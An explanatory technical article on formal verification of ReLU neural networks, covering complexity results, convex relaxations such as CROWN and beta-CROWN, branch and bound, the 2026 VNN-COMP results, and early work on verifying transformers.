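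Each ReLU in this network has only a few non-zero weights, none of them very large. Froese and colleagues conclude that keeping the weights few and small doesn't remove the difficulty.

Although the running time is "essentially optimal", Froese and colleagues don't know whether n^(cd) steps could be enough for some c below 1. Halving the exponent for the ACAS Xu dimensions would reduce 10⁵¹ steps to about 10²⁵. The theorem also describes how the number of steps grows as d increases, so it can't show that any particular network with five inputs is hard to verify.

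The same lower bound applies to computing the Lipschitz constant, so using a grid does not avoid it. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) extends the hardness result to convex networks, whose slope never decreases along any line, when changes are measured by ordinary straight-line distance. If one instead uses the largest change in any variable, as above, Froese and colleagues can compute K for a convex network by solving 2ᵈ linear programs of moderate size. The small network is convex, so four would be enough.

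### Hard networks with a single input

A network with only one input can still be hard to verify if it has many layers. Consider the function

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

The tent function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying it twice produces two tents side by side. Applying it 20 times takes only 40 ReLUs and produces 2²⁰ linear pieces, over a million. The slope also reaches 2²⁰, so checking the function on a grid would take millions of points.

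*APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses this folding to show that even for networks with one input, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of K within about 5%, unless P = NP. Froese and colleagues proved the same for any constant factor.

Verification is NP-hard even with one input if the number of layers is unlimited, because the digits of one number can store several choices. For example, the input 407 chooses variables 4, 0 and 7 out of ten. The first layers read off one digit each, and later layers check whether the choice satisfies a logical formula. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent in the running time must grow with both the number of inputs and the number of layers. For some networks with many of both, it must grow like the product of the two numbers rather than their sum.

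Limiting the width (the number of units in each hidden layer) doesn't help much either. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete even for networks of width 4 with a single input between 0 and 1. Their network reads an assignment of true and false from the input's digits in base 4, where 1 stands for true and 3 for false. Binary digits would not work because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½, and a ReLU network can't compute a jump. Using only 1 and 3 leaves gaps between the valid inputs, and the network's output can change gradually across those gaps.

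Most numbers between 0 and 1 contain digits that no valid code uses, and any of these numbers could be a counterexample. To rule them out, a part of the network two units wide computes an error that is zero only very close to one of the 2ⁿ valid codes for n variables. The remaining units check the clauses one after another. At width 1, verification takes polynomial time because the output can only rise or only fall as the input increases. The complexity of verification at widths 2 and 3 is an open question.

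Which quantities may grow makes the difference:

| Fixed | Free to grow | Deciding whether a counterexample exists |
|---|---|---|
| inputs and layers | units per layer | polynomial time, with an exponent that grows with inputs and layers |
| one hidden layer | inputs and units | NP-complete |
| one input | layers and units | NP-complete |
| one input and width 4 | layers | NP-complete |
| total number of ReLUs | inputs | polynomial time |

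Running a network repeatedly has the same effect as adding layers. A controller does this when each of its outputs influences its next input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that a network of width 4, run repeatedly, can imitate any computer program by storing each half of the program's memory in one number. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always decide whether such a network will reach a forbidden set. With a limit, the problem is decidable, but deciding it can take time exponential in the number of steps.

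These constructions depend on extremely steep functions. In the network of Bournez and colleagues, the slope grows exponentially with the number of variables multiplied by the number of clauses. A deep network with one input and a known K of 1,000 is easy to verify. If the input ranges from 0 to 1 and the tested outputs stay at least 0.01 below the limit, testing a grid of 50,000 points is enough to prove that every output is below the limit.

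### Problems with few free inputs

A network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 1,000 units has about five million weights, but a grid of 100 points per axis takes 10¹⁰ tests, the same number as for an ACAS Xu network. Each test takes longer, and whether the grid is fine enough depends on K.

A property can also leave only a few variables free, even in a network with many inputs. For example, if the only change allowed to an image is to brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount, the allowed images lie on a line. Hanin and Rolnick found in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) that the average number of linear regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. A verifier can follow the line from one region to the next and check each exactly, even if the network has a million units.

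Natural data may have few dimensions, but this makes a property easier to guarantee only if the property is restricted to such data. Researchers often assume that real images lie near a low-dimensional surface inside the space of all possible images, and Froese and colleagues give this as a reason to study networks with few inputs. Local robustness is not restricted to that surface, since it also covers images with random-looking noise.

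Restricting the property to the surface would require an exact description of the surface. If that description is another neural network, which turns a few numbers into an image, then that network's layers become part of the verification problem. The proof would also no longer cover images that an attacker has altered by adding noise, because those images would lie off the surface.

### Splitting inputs or splitting units

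Most verifiers compute a rough bound on the output and divide the problem only where the bound is too loose to prove the property, so they don't need a full grid or a full list of regions. They can cut the range of an input in two or split a ReLU into its active and inactive cases. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes each subproblem as a part of the input set together with a list of ReLUs whose state is fixed, so a verifier can use both methods.

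Cutting an input range works well when there are few inputs. If the uncertainty in the output is the sum of equal contributions from each input, halving one range removes a tenth of the uncertainty when there are five inputs, but only one part in 6,144 when there are 3,072.

Bunel and colleagues give two more reasons why input splits suit small problems. A smaller input set tightens the bounds in every layer, while splitting a ReLU may barely tighten the bounds in the layers before it. Fixing the states of several ReLUs can also produce contradictory conditions, which splitting the input can't. But their best rule for choosing an input tries splitting each one and keeps the split that improves the bound most. Each split therefore takes five trials for ACAS Xu and 3,072 for the colour image.

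For images, splitting ReLUs usually works better than splitting input ranges. Each ReLU split makes one unit exactly linear, and the number of possible combinations depends on the number of unstable ReLUs rather than directly on the number of inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) and *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) both give this as the reason verifiers for larger inputs moved from input splits to ReLU splits. For the same reason, Marabou by default splits input ranges only for networks with at most ten inputs.

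Input splits still have the advantage that they work with any activation function. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that splitting a sigmoid unit can tighten the bounds but can't make a verifier complete.

The input dimension still affects a verifier that splits ReLUs, because letting more inputs vary makes more ReLUs unstable. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* measured this by letting different shares of the input variables vary, with 45 test problems for each share. The proportion of unstable ReLUs rose as the share increased. When many ReLUs are unstable, each split improves the bounds only slightly.

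## Bounding the output instead of computing it exactly

To prove that a network's output never exceeds a limit, a verifier can compute an upper bound on the output and check that the bound is no larger than the limit. An upper bound is a number guaranteed to be at least as large as every output. Computing one takes much less computation than finding the exact largest output.

Verifiers usually get bounds on a network's output from a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every value a unit can take and possibly some it cannot. An upper bound within the limit set by the property proves the property, but a higher bound doesn't show whether the property holds.

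### Two relaxations of the small network

The small network f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y), with x and y between −1 and 1, has a maximum output of 2. Interval arithmetic, the crudest relaxation, keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each unit. Both x + y and x − y lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU returns between 0 and 2, and the sum lies between 0 and 4. These bounds prove that the output never exceeds 4, but they are too loose to prove that it never exceeds 2 or 3.

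The bound is too high because the two ReLUs never return 2 at the same input. The first returns 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1). An interval records how large a value can get, but not which inputs make it large.

The triangle relaxation keeps some of this information. For a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, it requires that

output ≥ 0, output ≥ z, output ≤ U·(z − L)/(U − L).

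These three lines enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between L and U. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. We get the same triangle if we write the ReLU using a variable that is either 0 or 1, then let that variable take any value between 0 and 1.

In the small network L = −2 and U = 2, so the upper line is (z + 2)/2. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives

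f(x, y) ≤ (x + y + 2)/2 + (x − y + 2)/2 = x + 2 ≤ 3.

This bound is tighter than 4 because the y terms cancel. The bound is still not exact. At (1, 0), for example, each ReLU has an input of 1 and returns 1, but its upper line allows 1.5.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can improve the bound by splitting the problem into two cases. When x + y ≤ 0, the first ReLU returns exactly 0, so only the second needs a relaxation. When x + y ≥ 0, the first ReLU returns exactly x + y.

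| Part of the square | Upper bound on f | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| all of it | x + 2 | 3 |
| x + y ≤ 0 | (x − y + 2)/2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| x + y ≥ 0 | 1.5x + 0.5y + 1 | 3, at (1, 1) |
| x + y ≥ 0 and x − y ≤ 0 | x + y | 2 |
| x + y ≥ 0 and x − y ≥ 0 | 2x | 2 |

After the first split, the bound is low enough to prove the property where x + y ≤ 0, but it is still 3 in the other part. Splitting that part on x − y lowers the bound to 2 in both halves, which completes the proof. This takes three parts, one fewer than enumerating every combination of states would take.

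This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier uses a relaxation to bound the output on each part, sets aside the parts whose bound is within the limit, then splits the rest and repeats. It can also run the real network at the input where the relaxed output is largest. If the limit were 1.9, that input might be (1, −1), where the real output is 2, so the verifier would have found a counterexample.

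*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the search as a tree in which the property holds only if it holds at every leaf. Like Reluplex, the verifier may have to split every unstable ReLU in the worst case. But tighter bounds let it finish parts of the search earlier, and if it stops before finishing the rest, it still has a valid bound. For example, after the first split of the small network, the upper bound on the output is 3.

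### Passing linear bounds back through the layers

With the triangle relaxation, finding the largest relaxed output is a linear program. Solving one such program is feasible, but branch and bound may need thousands. Many verifiers therefore use a faster method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018 under the name CROWN. It uses only one upper and one lower line for each unstable ReLU and works backwards from the output:

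1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLUs.
2. Replace each ReLU by a line. For an upper bound on the output, use the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative.
3. Replace each ReLU's input by its formula in terms of the layer before, and collect terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain. Then set each input to whichever end of its range makes the result largest.

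For the small network, this is the calculation that gave x + 2. Collecting terms before inserting any numbers lets the y terms cancel.

The lines depend on each ReLU's range, L to U. The verifier finds L and U by running the same procedure with each hidden unit in turn as the output, starting from the first layer. The total running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

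### Choosing the slopes

The upper line is fixed once L and U are known, but there are many possible lower lines. A ReLU's output is at least 0 and at least z, so it is also at least α·z for any slope α between 0 and 1. For the small network this gives

f(x, y) ≥ α₁(x + y) + α₂(x − y).

The lowest value of the right-hand side on the square is −2 times the larger of the two slopes. Slopes of 1 give a lower bound of −2, while slopes of 0 give 0, which is exact.

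In a larger network, the best slope for one ReLU depends on the slopes chosen for all the others. CROWN sets each slope by a simple rule based on L and U. α-CROWN, introduced by Xu and colleagues, instead adjusts the slopes by gradient steps while keeping the network's weights fixed. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting them at any time without risking a false proof.

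For given inner bounds, the best slopes give the same result as solving the linear program. But α-CROWN can do better than a linear program with fixed inner bounds, because the slopes also affect those bounds. Suppose that a second layer contains the unit ReLU(f). Its input is never negative, so it is always active. Slopes of 1 in the first layer give a lower bound of only −2 on this input, so the verifier has to relax the unit. Slopes of 0 are enough to prove that the unit is always active, so it needs no relaxation. A linear program can't make this improvement, since treating L and U as variables would make the problem non-linear.

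### Adding the splits

Each split adds a condition on the inputs, such as x + y ≥ 0. CROWN and α-CROWN treat the split ReLU as linear, but they bound the final linear function over all inputs, including those that violate the condition.

In the part of the square where both ReLUs are active, f is 2x. Over the whole square, the lowest value of 2x is −2. But in this part x + y and x − y are both at least 0, so x can't be negative and the true lowest value is 0. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, include such conditions by means of multipliers. Subtracting a non-negative quantity can only lower a value, so in this part of the square

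2x ≥ 2x − β₁(x + y) − β₂(x − y)

for any β₁ and β₂ that are at least 0. If both are 1, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, which gives the exact lower bound. The verifier finds good multipliers by gradient steps, together with the slopes, and again every allowed choice gives a valid bound.

The multipliers can also reveal contradictory splits. Suppose one ReLU has input x and another has input x − ½, and the verifier assumes the first is inactive and the second is active. Then x ≤ 0 and x ≥ ½. If both conditions have the same multiplier β, the x terms cancel and the lower bound rises by β/2. Since β can be arbitrarily large, the bound can grow without limit, which proves that no input meets both conditions.

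Xu and colleagues showed that branch and bound can fail to determine whether a property holds, even after splitting every ReLU, if it has no way to detect such contradictions. Their verifier therefore used a linear program when it could not decide. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with the multipliers is sound and complete for ReLU networks without a separate solver.

Linear programming solvers are hard to run in parallel on graphics processors. CROWN mostly multiplies matrices, which graphics processors do quickly, and it can bound many parts of the problem at once. Xu and colleagues processed these parts in batches of 200 or 400.

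Wang and colleagues compared their verifier, β-CROWN, with an older one based on linear programs, using 100 robustness queries about one network for small colour images. The older verifier examined about 1,000 branches per query in an average of 39 minutes, and 36% of its queries reached the one-hour time limit. With the same rule for choosing splits, β-CROWN examined about 510,000 branches per query in an average of under four minutes, and 6% timed out. The combined verifier, α,β-CROWN, won the 2021 verification competition.

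### Why the bounds get looser with depth

Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds even without ReLUs. Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1, and a linear layer turns (x, y) into (x + y, x − y). Applying the layer twice gives (2x, 2y), so both results lie between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −2 to 2 after the first layer and −4 to 4 after the second, because it ignores that x + y and x − y depend on the same variables. The final intervals are twice as wide as necessary, and each further pair of layers doubles that factor. After 20 layers, they are 1,024 times as wide as necessary.

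*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines tightness as the true width of the output range divided by the width that interval arithmetic gives. It proves that for linear networks with random weights, tightness falls exponentially with depth and polynomially with width. Random weights have mixed signs, so many of their contributions cancel in the true range but add up in the intervals. In a two-layer linear network, interval arithmetic is exact only if all paths from any one input to any one output contribute with the same sign. In one of the paper's examples, a small classifier always scores the wrong label at least 0.3 below the right one, but interval arithmetic only shows that the wrong label's score is at most 0.6 above.

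CROWN is exact on linear layers because it doesn't replace the formulas with numbers until the end. Its errors come from unstable ReLUs, and these errors also accumulate. The gap between a ReLU and its upper line is widest at z = 0, where it equals U·|L|/(U + |L|). Doubling both L and U therefore doubles the width of the range and the widest gap.

Loose inner bounds can also make a stable unit look unstable. Suppose a second layer contains ReLU(f) and ReLU(2.5 − f), and the output is their sum. Since f always lies between 0 and 2, both units are active and the output is always 2.5. If the verifier can establish only that f is at most 3, it cannot rule out that the second unit is inactive, and the triangle relaxation then gives an output of up to 3. If the verifier uses interval arithmetic for the inner bounds, the upper bound on f is 4, and the bound on the output rises to 3.625.

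### The single-neuron convex barrier

Better slopes and inner bounds can improve this kind of relaxation only up to a point. Salman and colleagues considered all methods that relax each unit separately, using a convex set that depends only on the unit's input and output. For a ReLU, the best such set is the triangle. The best possible inner bounds come from solving two linear programs for every hidden unit, layer by layer. The triangle and these inner bounds together give the tightest bound that any method of this kind can reach, a limit they call the convex relaxation barrier.

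The barrier applies to interval arithmetic, CROWN and linear programs that use the triangle relaxation. Salman and colleagues proved that it also applies to several methods that start from Lagrange multipliers instead of relaxed units. It applies too to α-CROWN without splits, which can beat a linear program that uses quickly computed inner bounds, but not one that uses the best inner bounds.

Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time, spread over 1,000 machines, to calculate the best relaxed bounds for a range of classifiers. One network had two hidden layers of 100 units and was trained on adversarial examples to classify handwritten digits. When every pixel could change by up to 0.1, PGD attacks found errors for 15.9% of the test images. A fast relaxed method could not rule out errors for 71.3%, and the best relaxation only lowered this to 61.6%. An exact solver,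 given an hour per image, narrowed the true figure to between 16.3% and 34.4%. So at least 27 percentage points of the 61.6% were due to the relaxation rather than the network.

The barrier mattered much less for a network of the same size that was trained with the relaxation. For that network, the true figure was 14.5%, the best relaxation gave 17.2%, and the fast method gave 18.3%.

Rewriting the network doesn't always help. The larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 is

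max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

which is at most 1, but the triangle relaxation gives 1.5. One might hope to find another network that computes the same function and gets an exact bound. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that no finite ReLU network does.

### Relaxing more than one input and output at a time

The triangle bounds a ReLU's output using z alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses all the values that make up z. This is still a relaxation of a single ReLU, but it can be tighter. In the small network, x is at most 1, so ReLU(x + y) is at most 1 + y and ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y. Adding the two gives f ≤ 2, the exact bound, without any split. The paper reports that a fast method based on such inequalities gives tighter bounds than triangles can.

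Multi-neuron relaxations instead constrain several ReLUs together. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1 and each ReLU computed by a separate unit, always outputs 0. If the units are relaxed separately, each triangle allows any value from 0 to ½ at x = 0, so the output can range from −½ to ½. A joint relaxation includes the fact that the two units are equal, which gives exactly 0.

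Computing the best joint relaxation of a whole layer is NP-hard. In a network with only one hidden layer, this relaxation always gives the exact largest output, and verifying such networks is already NP-hard. Practical multi-neuron methods therefore relax small groups of ReLUs together.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that joint relaxation can't give exact bounds for every network if it treats each layer separately. This holds even with unlimited computation and the most precise convex description of all the units in a layer.

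In one of their constructions, the input x lies between −1 and 1 and the first layer computes u = ReLU(x + 1) and v = ReLU(x). As x increases, the point (u, v) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The rest of the network computes

2·|u − 1| + 2·|v − ½|

which is at least 1 everywhere on this path. But any convex set that contains (0, 0) and (2, 1) also contains the point halfway between them, (1, ½), where the formula gives 0. The later layers receive the relaxed set as their input, and their own constraints can't remove a point from it. No layer-by-layer relaxation can therefore prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output by 1,000 increases the error from 1 to 1,000.

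Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't solve the problem either. One can separate the two halves of the network with extra layers that pass u and v on unchanged. With enough of them, no group of layers relaxed together includes both halves. For any fixed share below 100%, even 99%, Mao, Zhang and Vechev constructed networks for which relaxing that share of the layers together gives a bound that is wrong by as much as one likes. They proved similar results for sigmoid and tanh networks. Only relaxing all the layers together always gives an exact bound, and computing that relaxation means solving the original problem.

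Like NP-completeness, this is a worst-case result, so a particular trained network may still get bounds that are good enough to prove the property.

### How exactness returns

Unlike the triangle relaxation, joint relaxation can become exact if one rewrites the network. Let a and b be the network's true lowest and highest outputs. Mao, Zhang and Vechev add a final step that turns the output v into

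a + ReLU(v − a) − ReLU(v − b).

This doesn't change the network's output, which already lies between a and b. But a joint relaxation of the two new ReLUs keeps their difference between 0 and b − a, so the relaxed output stays between a and b too. The method can't be used to find a and b, since one has to know them in advance. It does prove that every continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces can be computed by some network for which a joint relaxation gives exact bounds. This is not true of the triangle relaxation, even for the maximum of two numbers.

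Splitting works without such advance knowledge. In the construction with u and v, the path bends at x = 0. If the verifier splits there, each half of the path is a straight line, which is convex, so the relaxation adds no false points. In general, layer-by-layer joint relaxation is exact on any part of the input set that stays convex after every layer. A part is certain to stay convex once all the ReLUs are stable on it, and it may do so earlier.

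The barriers therefore limit the bound a verifier can get for each part of the problem, but not branch and bound as a whole. Every split replaces a relaxed ReLU with an exact one. When no unstable ReLUs remain, the problem is linear and even single-neuron bounds are exact, provided the verifier accounts for the split conditions.

Joint relaxation can reduce the number of parts a verifier must examine. To find the largest of d numbers exactly, a verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately may have to examine 2ᵈ⁻¹ parts, which is more than a million for 21 numbers, while a suitable joint relaxation needs only one. Mao, Zhang and Vechev also proved that the best layer-by-layer joint relaxation never needs more parts in the worst case than a single-neuron relaxation. However, bounding each part takes much more computation with joint relaxation.

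In practice, bounds that are quick to compute, combined with many splits, have often worked better than slower bounds without splits. Wang and colleagues measured the share of test images that each method could prove robust. PRIMA is a multi-neuron method, and the last column gives an upper limit on this share, based on PGD attacks.

| Network | CROWN, no splits | PRIMA, no splits | β-CROWN with splits | Upper limit |
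|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, 5 × 100 units | 16.0% | 51.0% | 69.9% | 84.2% |
| Digits, convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 1.0% | 44.5% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| Colour images, residual network | 24.1% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

On the first network, PRIMA averaged 159 seconds per image and β-CROWN 102. Wang and colleagues also used an exact solver to tighten some inner bounds on that network, so the comparison isn't purely between splits and joint relaxation. On the second network, PRIMA averaged 136 seconds and β-CROWN 21. A method based on semidefinite programming, which uses curved relaxations, reached 43.4% on the second network but needed more than 20 hours per image. On the residual network, bounds that take little compute came close to the upper limit on their own.

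A verifier can also combine splits with a few joint relaxations. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, added joint relaxations to Marabou for only a small selection of units. They chose these units with rules that other verifiers use to decide which ReLU to split next, since those rules already identify units whose relaxation is too loose. The new version solved 49% more robustness queries for handwritten digits than the standard one and took 17% less time.

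## What present verifiers can prove, and how far to trust them

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs the leading verifiers on the same problems. Its 2026 results show broadly how well bounds and splits work in practice. They also include more than a thousand wrong or unsupported answers, which help show how far to trust a verdict.

### The 2026 competition

Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a group of related problems. The people who propose a benchmark also set its time limits, which should total no more than six hours. Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on rented cloud computers of equal cost. Ten of them used a machine with a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory.

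A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a time-out earns nothing, so one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. This gives a benchmark with 12 problems the same weight as one with 1,080.

The main track, which the organisers call the regular track, had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 problems. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines fast linear bounds with splits. It decided 3,164 problems, or 94%. It also decided all 245 problems in a smaller second track. These are the main-track results for five of the tools:

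| Tool | Place | Decided | Holds | Violated | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple is a basic program that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote as a baseline. It searches for counterexamples with PGD, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Most of the progress from more advanced methods is therefore in proving that properties hold.

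Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines methods from earlier verifiers, such as α-CROWN's adjustable slopes, with a fast branch-and-bound program for graphics processors that its developers think may be new. Vibecheck decided only 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research, and it received no penalties.

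### What the 94% leaves out

The competition's problems are not a random sample of what people might want to prove about the networks they use. Participants propose many of the benchmarks, and a benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators. The competition also limits each benchmark to six hours, which excludes any property that would take a week to prove.

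Some of these choices make the competition harder. For three image benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed every problem that a simple CROWN-like method could solve. Another benchmark has 60 problems about networks trained to be easy to verify, and α,β-CROWN decided only 38 of them.

safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, also supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 problems in the total. Its networks have about 4,000 weights and 30 inputs. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share falls from 94% to 91%.

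Most important, many of the input sets are tiny. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly. In its developers' examples, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. The best tools proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. A robot's camera would usually move much further between two pictures.

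The results for individual benchmarks are more informative than the total. These are α,β-CROWN's:

| Benchmark | Weights | Free inputs | Problems | Holds | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
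| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (larger photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Each tool had 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, and three tools decided all 186. PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 problems, which appear to be the ones for property 1. Reluplex had averaged two hours and forty minutes per proof of that property. Part of the difference comes from hardware, but better methods must also account for much of a speed-up of several thousand times.

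A network with more weights can be easier to verify. The lattice networks have up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, and five tools decided all 32 problems. The property to prove is that the output stays above or below a given number for every input in a square. The vision transformers have about a thousandth as many weights, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 problems undecided. Those problems concern local robustness when every colour value may change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale.

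VGGNet16, a well-known image classifier, is the largest network in the competition. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, with time limits that averaged 20 minutes. But some of those properties let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change. The 18 proofs are for selected pictures and cover very little of what the network does, so they don't show that a network with 138 million weights is verifiable.

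The traffic-sign networks were the worst case. Most of their weights can only be 1 or −1, and their activation function jumps from −1 to 1 instead of rising gradually. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, and the other nine may or may not hold.

### Transformers and language models

A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Its attention layers then replace each token's numbers with a weighted average over several tokens. The network computes the weights from the text.

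Attention is difficult for a verifier because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose a and b each lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic then puts their product between −1 and 1. If a and b are equal, the product is a² and can't be negative, but the intervals don't record that they are equal. Attention also uses the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so every weight depends on every score.

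The vision transformers in the competition, which classify images instead of text, were simplified for this reason. They have two or three layers, compared with dozens in large models, and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team also replaced layer normalization, a standard component, with a simpler one. In another benchmark, some networks that generate pictures of a road also contain transformers. That benchmark's networks have up to 68 million weights but only five free inputs, and the two best tools decided 20 of its 21 problems.

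With language models, even choosing the input set is a problem. For example, we might want to prove that a model never gives a certain kind of answer to a prompt of up to ten tokens. GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ such prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model may have to try every prompt in the worst case. A practical proof needs an input set with a compact description, such as a grammar that generates all the allowed prompts.

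A limit on the Lipschitz constant doesn't help much either, according to the same paper. Such a limit applies to distances between embeddings, not to the strings of tokens that the property is about. The bounds also get looser with each layer. And a model with a low Lipschitz constant can't switch its attention sharply from one token to another, as many tasks require.

Most current proofs therefore keep the text fixed and let its embeddings vary slightly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for BERT-tiny, which has 4.4 million weights and classifies sentences as positive or negative, and for the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights and 12 layers. For GPT-2, the property is that the highest-scoring next token stays the same.

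The method uses zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points formed by adding a weighted sum of fixed directions to a centre point, where each weight can vary between −1 and 1. Two quantities that share a weight vary together, so a zonotope preserves some of the dependence that intervals lose. Tracking all 50,257 scores with a zonotope would take too much computation, so the method tracks only some of them this way.

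These results are weaker than proofs because the method multiplies part of its bound by a safety factor that the researchers chose by testing. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of cases at a perturbation size of 0.002, but some of its bounds seem to have been wrong. With a factor of 2, it certified 40%, and the tests found no errors in 450 cases. Those cases came from only 150 different samples, so by the 3/n rule the failure rate on similar samples is below about 2%. A perturbation of 0.002 is also much smaller than the change that replacing a word usually causes.

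Other researchers are working on the same problem with sound relaxations. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies CORA, another verifier that uses zonotopes, to language models and notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness. In September 2026, NeuralSAT's developers proposed ZonoGPT, a relaxation that their paper's title describes as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

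Memory also limits verifiers, which have to store bounds or sets as well as the network itself. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) adapts two techniques that AI developers use to split a large model across several graphics processors. This can make room for larger networks, but it doesn't tighten the bounds.

In the safeNLP benchmark, the verifier checks only small classifiers, which read sentences that an existing language model has turned into numbers. One classifier should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

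α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. But a counterexample is just a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that the language model would turn into that point. A proof has a gap too, because a new rewording of the same sentence may land outside the box.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a general verifier that now handles video classifiers and networks that work on graphs, such as models of a power grid. It can also check some fairness properties, for example that a credit decision stays the same when only a sensitive attribute changes. Its list of supported networks doesn't include transformers. For networks too large for a proof, the verifier offers a statistical guarantee based on conformal inference.

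Proofs about transformers exist, but mainly for small models and small changes to a single input. Verifiers are still very far from proving a general statement about how a large language model behaves.

### Wrong answers

A verifier is a complicated program and may contain errors. In the main track, the organisers counted 1,135 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A new tool, Agate, produced 955 of them. Its developer, David Shriver, attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Seven other tools produced the remaining 180, including 94 from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum.

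The count combines two very different faults. One is harmless: a tool correctly reports a violation but writes the counterexample down incorrectly, and anyone who runs the network on that counterexample will notice the mistake. The other is reporting that a property holds when it doesn't, which may lead the user to rely on a false guarantee.

False guarantees are also harder to detect. The organisers generally don't know the right answer, so a tool loses points for a wrong "holds" only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT answered "holds" on all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. The benchmark's developers had removed the images for which PGD found a counterexample, and no tool in the competition found one for the remaining images. ACT may have proved all 200 properties, but a program that prints "holds" every time would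 have received the same score on this benchmark. ACT did receive ten penalties on other benchmarks.

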